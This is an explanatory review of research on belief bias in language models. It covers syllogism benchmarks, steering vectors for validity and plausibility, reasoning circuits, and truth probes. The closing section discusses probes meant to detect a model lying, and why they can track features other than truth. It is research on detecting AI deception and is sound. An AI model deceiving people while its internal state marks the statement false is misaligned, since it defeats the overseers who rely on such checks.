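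Bertolazzi and colleagues write that explicit reasoning almost eliminates the bias in Qwen2.5-32B, whose CE fell from 0.348 to 0.095. But the number of errors also fell, from 75 to 23, and that limits how high CE can go. If the four cells count equally, CE cannot exceed twice the error rate, and it reaches that limit when validity and plausibility conflict in every item the model gets wrong. Qwen2.5-32B came close to the limit with and without chain of thought. Validity and plausibility conflicted in 73 of its 75 errors without chain of thought and in 22 of its 23 errors with it, so the errors that remained still followed plausibility.

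Signal detection theory gives similar results. With chain of thought, d′ rises to 3.16 for plausible conclusions and 4.03 for implausible ones, and the criterion c is −0.48 and 0.57 respectively. The gap between the two criteria falls by 44 per cent, from 1.86 to 1.05, whereas CE falls by 73 per cent. Much of the improvement in CE therefore comes from better discrimination. The exact percentages depend on the correction for cells with perfect accuracy, because the model now rejects all 102 invalid arguments with implausible conclusions.

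This helps to explain why other researchers have been less impressed by chain of thought. According to *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), written reasoning often carries over the belief bias of direct answers. In one example, the model's reasoning relied on birds not being cows, which has no bearing on validity. The paper found this pattern consistently when validity and plausibility conflicted, which is also when Qwen2.5-32B kept making mistakes. However, the paper's set-up may have made chain of thought look worse than it is. Models could write at most 512 tokens, so some responses may have stopped before the model reached a conclusion. If a response contained no clearly marked answer, a program searched its last 200 characters for a word such as "valid".

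### When a constant answer looks like belief bias

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models from eight organisations on 160 syllogisms, asking whether each was "correct" or "incorrect". On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when an argument's validity and plausibility agreed than when they conflicted. This gap was under 2 points for the four most accurate models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6) and reached 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

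If the four cells are equal in size, this gap is the same as CE. In this test they are far from equal. The published totals are 76 valid and 84 invalid arguments, 38 plausible conclusions and 122 others, and 82 arguments in which validity and plausibility agree. Only one set of cells fits these totals:

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible conclusion** | 18 | 20 |
| **Other conclusion** | 58 | 64 |

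A model that answers "incorrect" to every argument has an accuracy of 78 per cent where validity and plausibility agree, because it is right about the 64 invalid arguments and wrong about the 18 valid ones. Where they conflict, it is right about 20 arguments and wrong about 58, an accuracy of 26 per cent. The gap of 52 points is larger than that of any model in the study, even though the model's answers don't depend on the conclusion. A model that always answers "correct" has a gap of −52 points. CE is zero for both because it compares plausible and implausible conclusions separately for valid and invalid arguments.

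Several of the real models gave nearly the same answer every time. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16 per cent of valid arguments and 2 per cent of invalid ones. The study does not give accuracy for each cell, but its other figures are enough to place CE within a narrow range.

| Model | Reported gap, in points | Implied CE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +46.9 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +31.6 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
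| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | +28.0 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | 0.13 to 0.15 |

Llama 3.2 3B, which looked like the most biased model, has a small CE. Gemma 3 27B favors plausible conclusions, although it had seemed biased against them. It accepted 93 per cent of valid arguments and more than half of invalid ones, and this tendency to answer "correct" hid its belief bias. Across all 14 models, the implied CE averages about 0.05, or 5 points, roughly half the reported gap.

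That average may be too low, because 80 of the 122 "other" conclusions are neither plausible nor implausible. Poddar and colleagues produced these 80 by rewriting every syllogism with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and counted them as unbelievable. So even CE here mostly compares plausible conclusions with neutral ones.

The best models may still have belief bias despite their small gaps. They were right at least 99 per cent of the time, which leaves almost no room for a gap. The two larger Gemini models made errors only where validity and plausibility conflicted. But in every error they rejected a valid argument, and 58 of the 76 valid arguments were in the conflicting group, so most such errors would probably fall there even without belief bias.

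Poddar and colleagues asked models whether a conclusion followed from its premises. They also report that the models struggle with plausibility, because the answers matched the believability of the conclusion only 56 per cent of the time. But a model that answered perfectly would match believability in 82 of the 160 cases, or 51 per cent, while always answering "incorrect" would match it 76 per cent of the time. The best models scored about 51 per cent, so their low scores mean that they answered the question they were asked.

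The study found no benefit from asking models to think step by step. However, the same prompt required a reply of exactly one word, so models without a built-in reasoning phase could not write out any steps.

### Other languages and other kinds of reasoning

Most of this research uses English syllogisms, but Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, wrote 5,000 in Japanese, all of them valid arguments for implausible conclusions. GPT-5-mini judged 99.7 per cent of them correctly, GPT-4o 79.5 per cent and GPT-4-turbo 59.5 per cent. Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, scored 7.2 per cent. GPT-5-nano scored 98.8 per cent with reasoning effort set to medium and 69.2 per cent with it set to the minimum, which fits the evidence that reasoning before answering helps.

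However, the test covers only one of the four cells, and the right answer is always "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" would score 100 per cent. A low score could reflect belief bias, a general bias against answering "yes", or a failure to answer at all. Some of the Japanese models produced reasoning until they ran out of tokens and never gave an answer.

In a follow-up experiment, Nguyen and colleagues retested GPT-4o with different prompts on 100 syllogisms it had got wrong. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected 87 of the errors, and warning the model that beliefs might conflict with logic corrected 76. But asking more politely also corrected 65. Polite wording gives no guidance about logic, so it may have just made the model more inclined to say "yes". This could also explain part of the gain from the other prompts. Only tests on invalid arguments, where "yes" is the wrong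 answer, could show how much.

Scores also differ between tests. On about 300 similar syllogisms from an older Japanese dataset, Claude 3 Opus scored 61 per cent and GPT-4o scored 94 per cent. A model's result on one set of syllogisms is therefore weak evidence of how it handles implausible conclusions in general.

A 2026 competition at SemEval, a series of workshops on language processing, was designed to compare belief bias across 12 languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. Some tasks also add irrelevant premises that systems must identify. The competition uses a "total content effect" to rank entries, which differs from CE because it averages the effect of plausibility with the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. A system that always answers "valid" would therefore have a total content effect of 50 points and a CE of zero.

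In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested whether models give up a conclusion when new evidence defeats it, a question related to belief bias. Each conversation describes invented objects. For example, it might say that a Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium, which suggests that a Zibber is made of titanium. If a later message says that the Zibber is an exception, the model should withdraw that conclusion. For cases in which the model had just answered "yes", the researchers compared its accuracy after supporting evidence with its accuracy after defeating evidence.

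On problems like this one, which are built from chains of general rules, the difference was 94 percentage points for GPT-5.1, which answered correctly only 3.5 per cent of the time after new evidence defeated the conclusion. For Qwen3-32B, the difference was 67 points without extended reasoning and 1 point with it. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, but its difference was 67 points. When new evidence defeated its conclusion, it correctly classified the evidence as weakening the conclusion 95 per cent of the time, but gave the right answer about the conclusion itself only 20 per cent of the time.

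Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits an existing belief and resist evidence against it. It differs from belief bias because nobody has background knowledge about Zibbers, and the "belief" is the model's own previous answer. An inclination to answer "yes" could also contribute, since a model that always answered "yes" would show a difference of 100 points. That can't be the whole explanation for GPT-5.1, because when the true answer changed during a conversation, it kept its first answer in 43 per cent of cases and changed it in the rest. On problems about properties passed down a hierarchy of categories, the difference for GPT-5.1 was only 25 points.

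There appear to be no published four-cell results for the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from older or smaller models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, which make very few errors on simple syllogisms. A test of newer models would need arguments from all four cells that are hard enough to cause mistakes, because CE cannot exceed twice the error rate.

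## How validity and plausibility are represented inside models

A biased answer is consistent with two explanations. The model may represent validity and plausibility in much the same way and so confuse them, or it may work them out separately, with both then influencing the answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues argue for the first explanation. They extracted a vector for validity and another for plausibility from the activations of ten models, and found that the two point in similar directions.

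### The validity and plausibility vectors

The researchers gave each model two tasks. In the validity task, the model judged the syllogisms from their four-cell test as "valid" or "invalid". In the plausibility task, it judged single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", as "true" or "false" in the real world. These 1,056 statements were possible conclusions of the same syllogisms, shown without their premises.

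For every item, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token before the model's answer. They grouped the activations by the model's own answers and took the difference in means at each layer:

v = mean activation before "valid" − mean activation before "invalid"

p = mean activation before "true" − mean activation before "false".

To test whether these vectors affect the answers, they steered each model toward the opposite of its original answer. They added v at one layer when the model had classified an argument as invalid, and subtracted it when the model had classified the argument as valid. They did the same with p in the plausibility task. Steering power is the proportion of answers that this flips. For both vectors, it was close to 0 in the early layers of Qwen2.5-32B and close to 1 in the late ones. The other models showed the same pattern, although steering worked well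 at fewer layers in Qwen3-4B.

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a separate set of about 16,000 syllogisms. They also found that information about validity and plausibility peaks in the same part of the model, the third quarter of its layers, though the two could still be represented along different directions there.

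To compare directions, Bertolazzi and colleagues used cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths:

cos θ = (v · p) / (|v| |p|).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to right angles. In the layers where steering power exceeded 0.75, the average similarity between the validity vector v and the plausibility vector p was between 0.48 and 0.64 (angles of 50 to 61 degrees) in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two models that the study examines most closely. The square of the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, here 23 to 41 per cent, so the vectors overlap a great deal but more than half of each is separate.

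Two control tasks tested whether any pair of yes-or-no judgments would overlap like this. In one, the models decided whether a term was a hypernym (a broader category) or a hyponym (a narrower one) of another, using the same words as the syllogisms. In the other, they classified requests as harmful or harmless. The vectors for these control tasks had similarities to v ranging from −0.17 to 0.13, so neither shared vocabulary nor the two-way choice explains the overlap.

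The argument of Bertolazzi and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. A single direction controls each judgment.
2. The two directions are similar, and the controls show that this similarity is specific to validity and plausibility.
3. Each vector can change the other judgment.
4. Models with more similar directions have more belief bias.

They conclude that models conflate validity with plausibility, and that this conflation explains belief bias. The steering results support the first claim well, since the vectors flip nearly every answer. However, a vector that flips answers could represent the judgment behind the answer or just the answer itself.

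### A general signal for "yes"

Answering "valid" or "true" confirms that what the model has just read is right, but answering "harmless" or "hypernym" does not. A model might therefore have a general signal for "yes, that's right" that appears in both v and p, and the control tasks could not detect it. A better control would ask the model to confirm something unrelated to logic or facts about the world, such as whether a sentence has seven words.

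There is good evidence that vectors of this kind mix a model's judgment with the way it has to express that judgment. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also took differences in means at the last token before the answer, but grouped the activations by the correct labels. In one task, four models had to say "yes" or "no" to whether a hypothesis followed from a passage, and the vector separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.866. When the question was reversed, so that "yes" meant the hypothesis did not follow, the same vector's AUROC dropped to 0.504, about chance.

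A vector that captured only the judgment would have stayed at about 0.87, while one that captured only the upcoming "yes" would have fallen to about 0.13, provided the models followed the reversed instruction. The result was halfway between, which suggests the vector captured a mixture of the two. In Qwen2.5-32B, a similar vector for whether a proposed answer was correct fell from 0.80 to 0.42.

Jang and colleagues also identified a small set of directions along which activations change when the instruction changes but the item stays the same. Removing these directions from the vector raised its AUROC on the reversed question about the hypothesis from 0.504 to 0.827. In their main experiments, on answer correctness, the removed directions accounted for about half of the vector's squared length.

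A component of that size could produce the similarity between v and p by itself. If half the squared length of each vector comes from the same "yes" signal and the remaining parts are orthogonal, the cosine similarity is 0.5, within the range that Bertolazzi and colleagues found. This is only a possibility, since their tasks and answer words were different. They could test it by removing the "yes" directions from both vectors and measuring the similarity again.

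Bertolazzi and colleagues' choice of layers makes the problem worse. They measured similarity in late layers, because their vectors can flip answers there, but those are also the layers where the judgment and its expression are most mixed. Halfway through the models, Jang and colleagues' vector for correctness worked about equally well on the original and reversed questions, with AUROCs of 0.786 and 0.783. At nine-tenths of the depth, its AUROC was 0.813 on the original questions but only 0.632 on the reversed ones.

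Two other findings are consistent with a general signal for "yes", but don't prove it. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports that steering along a truth direction works about as well when the model must answer "yes" or "no" as when it must answer "true" or "false". When the researchers didn't restrict the answers, the models sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein". Steering a representation of either truth or agreement could have this effect. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that asking whether a statement is correct changes the truth direction if the prompt also ends with a cue to answer. Without that cue, the direction stays close to the one found when the model just reads the statement. The direction researchers find therefore depends partly on whether the model is about to answer.

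### Vectors built from biased answers

Grouping activations by the model's own answers also mixes plausibility into v, because a biased model is more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion is plausible. The two groups therefore differ in plausibility as well as in judged validity. The published accuracies for Qwen2.5-32B on the 384 test syllogisms show how large this difference is.

| Share of conclusions that are plausible | Arguments called valid | Arguments called invalid |
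|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67% (114 of 169) | 38% (81 of 215) |
| Chain of thought | 53% (90 of 171) | 49% (105 of 213) |
| A judge who makes no mistakes | 46% (75 of 162) | 54% (120 of 222) |

When the model answers directly, the two groups differ by 30 percentage points. Suppose the model represents validity and plausibility in orthogonal directions of equal strength. The vector v would then contain the whole validity component and 30 per cent of the plausibility component, and its cosine similarity with p would be 0.29. A similarity of 0.48 would require the full plausibility component to be 1.8 times as long as the validity component. Biased grouping could therefore explain some of the similarity, and perhaps most of it if plausibility strongly affects the activations.

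But this explanation fails for chain of thought, where the groups differ by only 3 points. That difference would produce almost no similarity, yet the measured similarity is about as high as before, so something else must account for most of it.

The researchers could remove this problem by calculating v separately for plausible and implausible conclusions and averaging the results. They could also group the activations by the correct answers, but they chose the model's answers because they wanted to study what the model "believes". The choice can make a large difference. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models 80 causal questions in which the evidence contradicted common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' yes-or-no answers were correct between 35 and 53 per cent of the time. A probe trained only on questions where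 the evidence agreed with common sense recovered the correct answer from the activations at least 97 per cent of the time. A vector built from the models' answers would have missed this information.

### Truth or plausibility?

Because the researchers count a statement as plausible if it is true, the vector p could represent truth. The models might then be confusing validity with truth instead of plausibility.

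Separating truth from plausibility requires different test material. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) describes vectors that distinguish probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. A sentence's position along the improbable-to-probable vector correlated strongly with people's ratings of how likely the event was, and less with the other properties tested. So models represent degrees of plausibility, at least for events. Researchers could compare v with this vector and with a truth vector built from surprising facts and familiar myths. If v resembled only the truth vector, models would be making a different mistake from people, who respond to what they find believable.

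### Does the similarity cause the bias?

The evidence for the third premise comes from steering each judgment with the other's vector. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the plausibility vector p flipped most validity judgments in some late layers, and the validity vector v flipped most judgments of truth. Steering power in this test exceeded 0.75 in at least one layer for nine of the ten models, and reached about 0.5 for the other, Qwen3-4B. The influence works in both directions, as it did in the experiments where logic interfered with people's judgments of believability.

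This result adds less than it seems to, because it largely follows from the similarity. Adding v moves the average "invalid" activation exactly onto the average "valid" one. Adding p moves it only part of the way in that direction:

fraction of the distance = (|p| / |v|) × cos θ.

If the vectors are equally long and their cosine similarity is 0.55, adding the plausibility vector p moves the activation 55 per cent of the way, just past the midpoint, where we might expect an answer to flip. Any two vectors with this much overlap could have the same effect, even if they share only a signal for "yes". Bertolazzi and colleagues did not report whether the harmlessness and hypernym vectors also flip validity judgments. Steering also shows only that adding p can change an answer, not that a plausible conclusion changes answers through this direction when nobody intervenes.

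For the fourth premise, the researchers compared 57 combinations of model and prompt. They started with ten models, each with three wordings of the prompt for direct answers and three for chain of thought, and excluded three combinations in which small models ignored the instruction to reason. They then fitted a regression to predict CE, their score for belief bias:

CE = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 (for direct answers only) + an adjustment for each model.

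The coefficient for similarity is statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.100 to 1.014. At a similarity of 0.56, the equation predicts a CE of 0.24 for direct answers and 0.05 for chain of thought. Raising the similarity from 0.48 to 0.64 adds 0.09 to the predicted CE, about half as much as switching from chain of thought to direct answers.

The 57 data points also come from only ten models in three families. The three Qwen2.5 models are by far the most biased, so if they also have unusually similar vectors, one family could account for much of the trend. The bias could also be raising the similarity, since v contains more plausibility when the model's answers are more biased. Calculating the vectors separately for plausible and implausible conclusions would avoid this second problem.

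### The puzzle of chain of thought

Chain of thought greatly reduced CE in most models, but it made no significant difference to the similarity between v and p (p = 0.625). With chain of thought, v could still flip plausibility judgments, and p could still flip validity judgments. If the similarity causes the bias, it is surprising that the bias can nearly disappear without a significant change in the similarity.

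One possible answer is that plausibility still has the same influence, but validity now outweighs it. Suppose a model calls an argument valid when a score is above zero. A plausible conclusion adds 1 to the score and an implausible one subtracts 1. If validity adds or subtracts only 0.5, plausibility decides every answer. Validity would decide every answer if written reasoning raised that 0.5 to 3 and the effect of plausibility stayed at 1.

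Plots of the activations in Qwen2.5-32B support this idea. With chain of thought, the "valid" and "invalid" clusters are tighter and farther apart, with fewer items near the boundary. But the explanation may be incomplete, because the gap between the model's criteria for plausible and implausible conclusions also shrank, and stronger logic alone would not reduce it.

Another possible explanation is that the vectors are taken too late to capture the source of belief bias. They come from the last token before the answer, after the chain of thought, when the model may already have written its conclusion and only has to report it. The vectors would then mainly capture the act of giving a positive or negative answer, which is the same with or without written reasoning. Belief bias would arise earlier, while the model is working through the argument. The similarity would therefore come mostly from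 a signal for "yes" and do little to cause the bias. The regression is weak evidence against this explanation.

Bertolazzi and colleagues do not resolve the puzzle, but they suggest tracking both representations throughout the chain of thought. Reversing the question in both tasks, so that "yes" means "invalid" in one and "false" in the other, would also help separate the model's judgment from its answer.

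### A circuit for syllogisms

Researchers can also trace which parts of a model produce an answer. An attention block contains several attention heads that run in parallel. At each token, a head assigns a weight to every token so far and adds information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token's vector. For example, a head might find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that came next. To learn what a head contributes, researchers can replace its output with zero or an average value, which is called ablating the head, and see how the model's answers change.

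*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) applied this approach to GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. The model had to complete syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct continuation is C, but the model might repeat B because the text already contains "All A are B". The researchers measured how much higher the model scored C than B.

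They then changed the second B to a new letter, so that the premises no longer connected. By copying activations from the original run into the altered one, a method called activation patching, they could see which heads restored the preference for C. The mechanism they found has four steps:

1. Early heads copy B from the first premise, which favors the wrong answer.
2. Other heads register that B appears in both premises.
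3. A head in the middle layers uses this information to suppress B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where it becomes the answer.

The model thus corrects a mistake it would otherwise tend to make, instead of applying a rule of logic. Researchers call such a set of parts that work together a circuit. This circuit was necessary for syllogisms made of letters, because ablating its heads reduced performance. It was also sufficient, because performance recovered fully when the researchers kept these heads and ablated all the others.

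The circuit was also necessary and sufficient for syllogisms with true premises. For false premises, such as "all pilots are people; all people are blond", it was necessary but not sufficient. Kim and colleagues infer that other heads, which encode knowledge of the world, contaminate the reasoning. That inference is doubtful, because if those heads mainly pushed the model towards believable answers, ablating them should have made it easier for the model to conclude that all pilots are blond. The result suggests that the model relies on heads outside the circuit to handle such arguments.

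Better evidence comes from changing the subject of the syllogism, for example by replacing "pilots" with another word. The subject doesn't affect whether the last word should be "blond" or "people". When the terms were letters, changing the subject made no difference on average to the model's preference for the correct answer. When they were real words, the preference, which is roughly the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, fell by an average of 0.66, but the effect varied widely (standard deviation 1.27). This drop shows that subject matter influences the answer, but not that belief does, because the new word may have weaker associations with the correct answer.

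Kim and colleagues also tested the circuit on 15 valid forms of syllogism and found it necessary and sufficient for all four forms that GPT-2 Medium completed correctly at least 60 per cent of the time. Versions of Pythia, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters suppressed the repeated term in a similar way. In the larger versions of GPT-2, more heads contributed and their roles were more complicated. All the test arguments were valid, so the study cannot explain why a model accepts an invalid argument with a plausible conclusion.

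More recent work has examined larger models, but on problems whose content is neither believable nor unbelievable. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on problems such as working out whether "not A or not B" is true when A is true and B is false. The models relied on the given facts mainly in early layers, on the logical expression in middle layers and on the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts. The analysis covers only problems that the models solved, but it suggests that they process logical form in an organised way, and that content could then interfere with this process.

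A model could compute validity and plausibility separately and still have similar vectors for them at the last token. Every attention head adds its output to the same running vector, so heads that respond to logic and heads that respond to content can push an answer in the same direction.

### Attention heads that respond to content

Some attention heads respond mainly to content, and they help explain why models make humanlike mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short problems about everyday situations. In one, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. When asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79 per cent of people correctly chose "colder". When the problem mentioned stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1 per cent did. Models made many of the same mistakes.

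To find the heads responsible, the researchers made two kinds of change to each problem. Relevant changes, such as replacing "north" with "south", altered the correct answer. Irrelevant changes, such as replacing a painting with a mountain, left it the same. They then used patching to estimate how much each head's response to a change affected the model's answer. They called a head content-sensitive if it responded more to irrelevant changes, and abstraction-sensitive if it responded more to relevant ones.

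In Gemma 4 12B, whose answers matched people's best, the activations of content-sensitive heads predicted how many people would solve a problem better than those of abstraction-sensitive heads did. Ablating content-sensitive heads also weakened the match between the model's answers and people's more than ablating random heads did, while ablating abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less. The pattern held across 15 models. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, the most accurate models tested, beat people by a wide margin and resembled them less, but the researchers did not analyze these two models' internal mechanisms.

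Ablating these heads also made the model less accurate, so they contribute to correct answers as well as errors. Knowing about stoves and stew usually helps with everyday problems, but the validity of a syllogism doesn't depend on its subject matter. The same kind of head could produce belief bias when a model judges syllogisms, but Studdiford and Lupyan did not test this. A direct test would be to ablate content-sensitive heads while a model judges arguments from all four cells, and check whether CE falls.

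### Why the two might be entangled

Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that models entangle validity and plausibility because training data contains few valid arguments with false premises. This explanation requires true conclusions to be more common among valid arguments than among invalid ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 98 per cent of valid arguments in the training data have true conclusions, compared with 90 per cent of invalid ones. By Bayes' rule, a true conclusion multiplies the odds that an argument is valid by 0.98/0.90, or 1.09, which barely changes them. A false conclusion multiplies them by 0.02/0.10, which cuts them to a fifth. A model that had learned this pattern would often reject valid arguments with implausible conclusions, but would seldom accept invalid arguments just because their conclusions were plausible.

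The models' direct answers fit this prediction. In nine of the ten models, plausibility affected accuracy more on valid arguments than on invalid ones, and in Qwen3-32B the effects were equal. In Qwen2.5-14B, plausibility changed accuracy by 60 percentage points on valid arguments and 12 on invalid ones. However, a model that rejects any argument containing a false statement would behave the same way.

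There is some evidence that the make-up of training data can create a direction for truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer model trained on artificial sequences that each state two facts, either both correct or both random. The model learned to represent whether the first fact was correct because this determined how confidently it could predict the second. A model might similarly learn to track validity and truth together if they usually occur together in its training data. Researchers could test this by training small models on text with different proportions of valid arguments from false premises. If the conjecture is right, both belief bias and the similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors should fall as that proportion rises.

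## What a truth probe may be tracking

Bertolazzi and colleagues made their plausibility vector from a model's judgments of single statements, and they counted true statements as plausible. Other researchers train classifiers on very similar material and call them truth probes. Many of these researchers want to detect lies by checking whether a model's activations mark a statement as false even when the model outputs it as true. Early truth probes were often accurate, but later tests showed that many of them responded to other properties that happened to accompany truth in the training data.

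### How researchers train truth probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes, which were small neural networks, to recognise true statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They held back one topic each time to test whether a probe had learned something more general than facts about the topics it was trained on. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA-30B. Their probes correctly classified between 69 and 97 per cent of the statements on the held-back topic.

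Most later probes use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activation x into a probability:

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−s).

Training fits the weights θ and the offset b to the labels. A difference-in-means probe instead scores each statement by v · x, where v is the difference-in-means vector. When the training and test statements come from the same dataset, Marks and Tegmark replace v · x with v · Σ⁻¹x, where Σ describes how activations vary within each class. This gives less weight to directions in which statements differ a lot for reasons unrelated to truth.

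"The Geometry of Truth" chose which activations to probe by changing "Chicago" to "Toronto" in "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and patching activations from one version into the other. The activations over the statement's last word and full stop strongly influenced whether the model output "TRUE", so the probes use those activations. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified over 95 per cent of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

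The difference-in-means and logistic regression probes differed more clearly in steering than in accuracy. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding the difference-in-means direction for statements about cities and their negations closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's responses to false and true statements about vocabulary, compared with 33 per cent for the logistic regression direction.

Both methods need labels, and people can't supply reliable labels for questions they are unable to answer themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs none, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It has four steps:

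1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the two words themselves no longer separate the versions.
4. Train a probe p to minimise a loss that rewards consistent and confident probabilities.

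The loss is the average over all questions of two terms:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory answers. A probe could make this term zero by giving 0.5 to every answer, but the confidence term penalises that. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is 0.25 if it gives 0.5 to both, and zero if it gives 1 to one and 0 to the other.

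Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2 per cent accurate, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 per cent for logistic regression trained with labels. It also seemed less affected by misleading prompts. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but CCS stayed above 82 per cent. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which made 50 per cent the lowest possible score.

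### Why consistency does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the consistency condition. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it. Suppose h is 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and a probe assigns p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. The probe gets a perfect score even though its answers depend only on the number of letters.

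The proof does not imply that training will find such a probe, because a linear probe can use only what the activations make available. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments with film reviews, adding "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

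A more realistic version of the experiment added the opinion of Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when Alice gave her opinion several times. These methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, and with the film reviews in the original experiments, that feature happened to be the correct answer.

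CCS failed on plain factual statements even without any added distraction. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a low loss but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate. In the last layer, they gave an average probability of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to those with one, although about half of each group was true. Subtracting each group's average activation should have removed the signal from the word "not", but the probes still separated the statements by it.

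Adding more rules of probability would not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that "x is true and commonly believed" and its denial also have probabilities that add up to 1, and the same holds if any other property replaces "commonly believed".

### Six properties that usually agree

Labels rule out features such as "Banana", but researchers can label a statement with confidence only if its truth is uncontroversial. Uncontroversial truths are also widely believed, easy to check and common in textbooks. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that a probe could track instead of truth, including being both true and easily verified online, and being either true or believed by most Westerners. A probe that tracked any of the eleven would have done well on their data.

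There are six main candidates for what a truth probe may be tracking. A probe tracking any of them would score "Paris is in France" highly, so testing for each one requires a statement on which it differs from the others.

| Property | What it means | A statement on which it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The statement is correct | "Venus takes longer to rotate once than to orbit the Sun", inside a story where Venus spins once an hour. It is true, but it sounds wrong, few people believe it and the story contradicts it. |
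| Plausibility | The statement is believable given background knowledge | "The village postman owns a bicycle", about a postman who doesn't. It is believable but false, and hardly anyone has a belief about it. |
| Common belief | Most members of some group accept the statement | "The aether carries light waves." Most physicists of the 1870s accepted this, but it is false and no longer sounds plausible. |
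| Probability of the text | The model expects these words | "The city of Paris is not in France." The last word is the likeliest country, but the statement is false and nobody believes it. |
| Truth given the context | The statement is correct if the preceding text is | "Paris is in Japan", after a story that puts it there. |
| The upcoming answer | The model is about to confirm the statement | "Seven times six is thirteen", after an instruction to answer every question with "yes". |

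A probe could also respond to a mixture of these properties, and the way a model acquires a truth direction may make some mixtures likely. The small model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* learned one because true statements appeared together in its training data. In real text, careful writers sometimes repeat a popular myth among accurate statements, so a direction learned this way would follow what reliable texts tend to assert, which is close to what their writers commonly believe.

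### Text probability and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark tested whether their truth probes tracked the probability of the text. They collected passages that made no factual claims and ended each one with either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. Probes trained to tell these endings apart were accurate on Spanish vocabulary, where true statements are also more probable. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements are less probable, such as negated statements. The truth probes did well on both kinds of dataset, so they must use more than text probability.

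The steering results were less clear. When Marks and Tegmark steered LLaMA-2-13B towards "TRUE" on false statements about vocabulary, the difference-in-means direction for probable text closed 70 per cent of the gap, nearly as much as the directions from true and false statements. They suggest the close correlation between truth and probability in the vocabulary data may explain this, but they list it as an open question.

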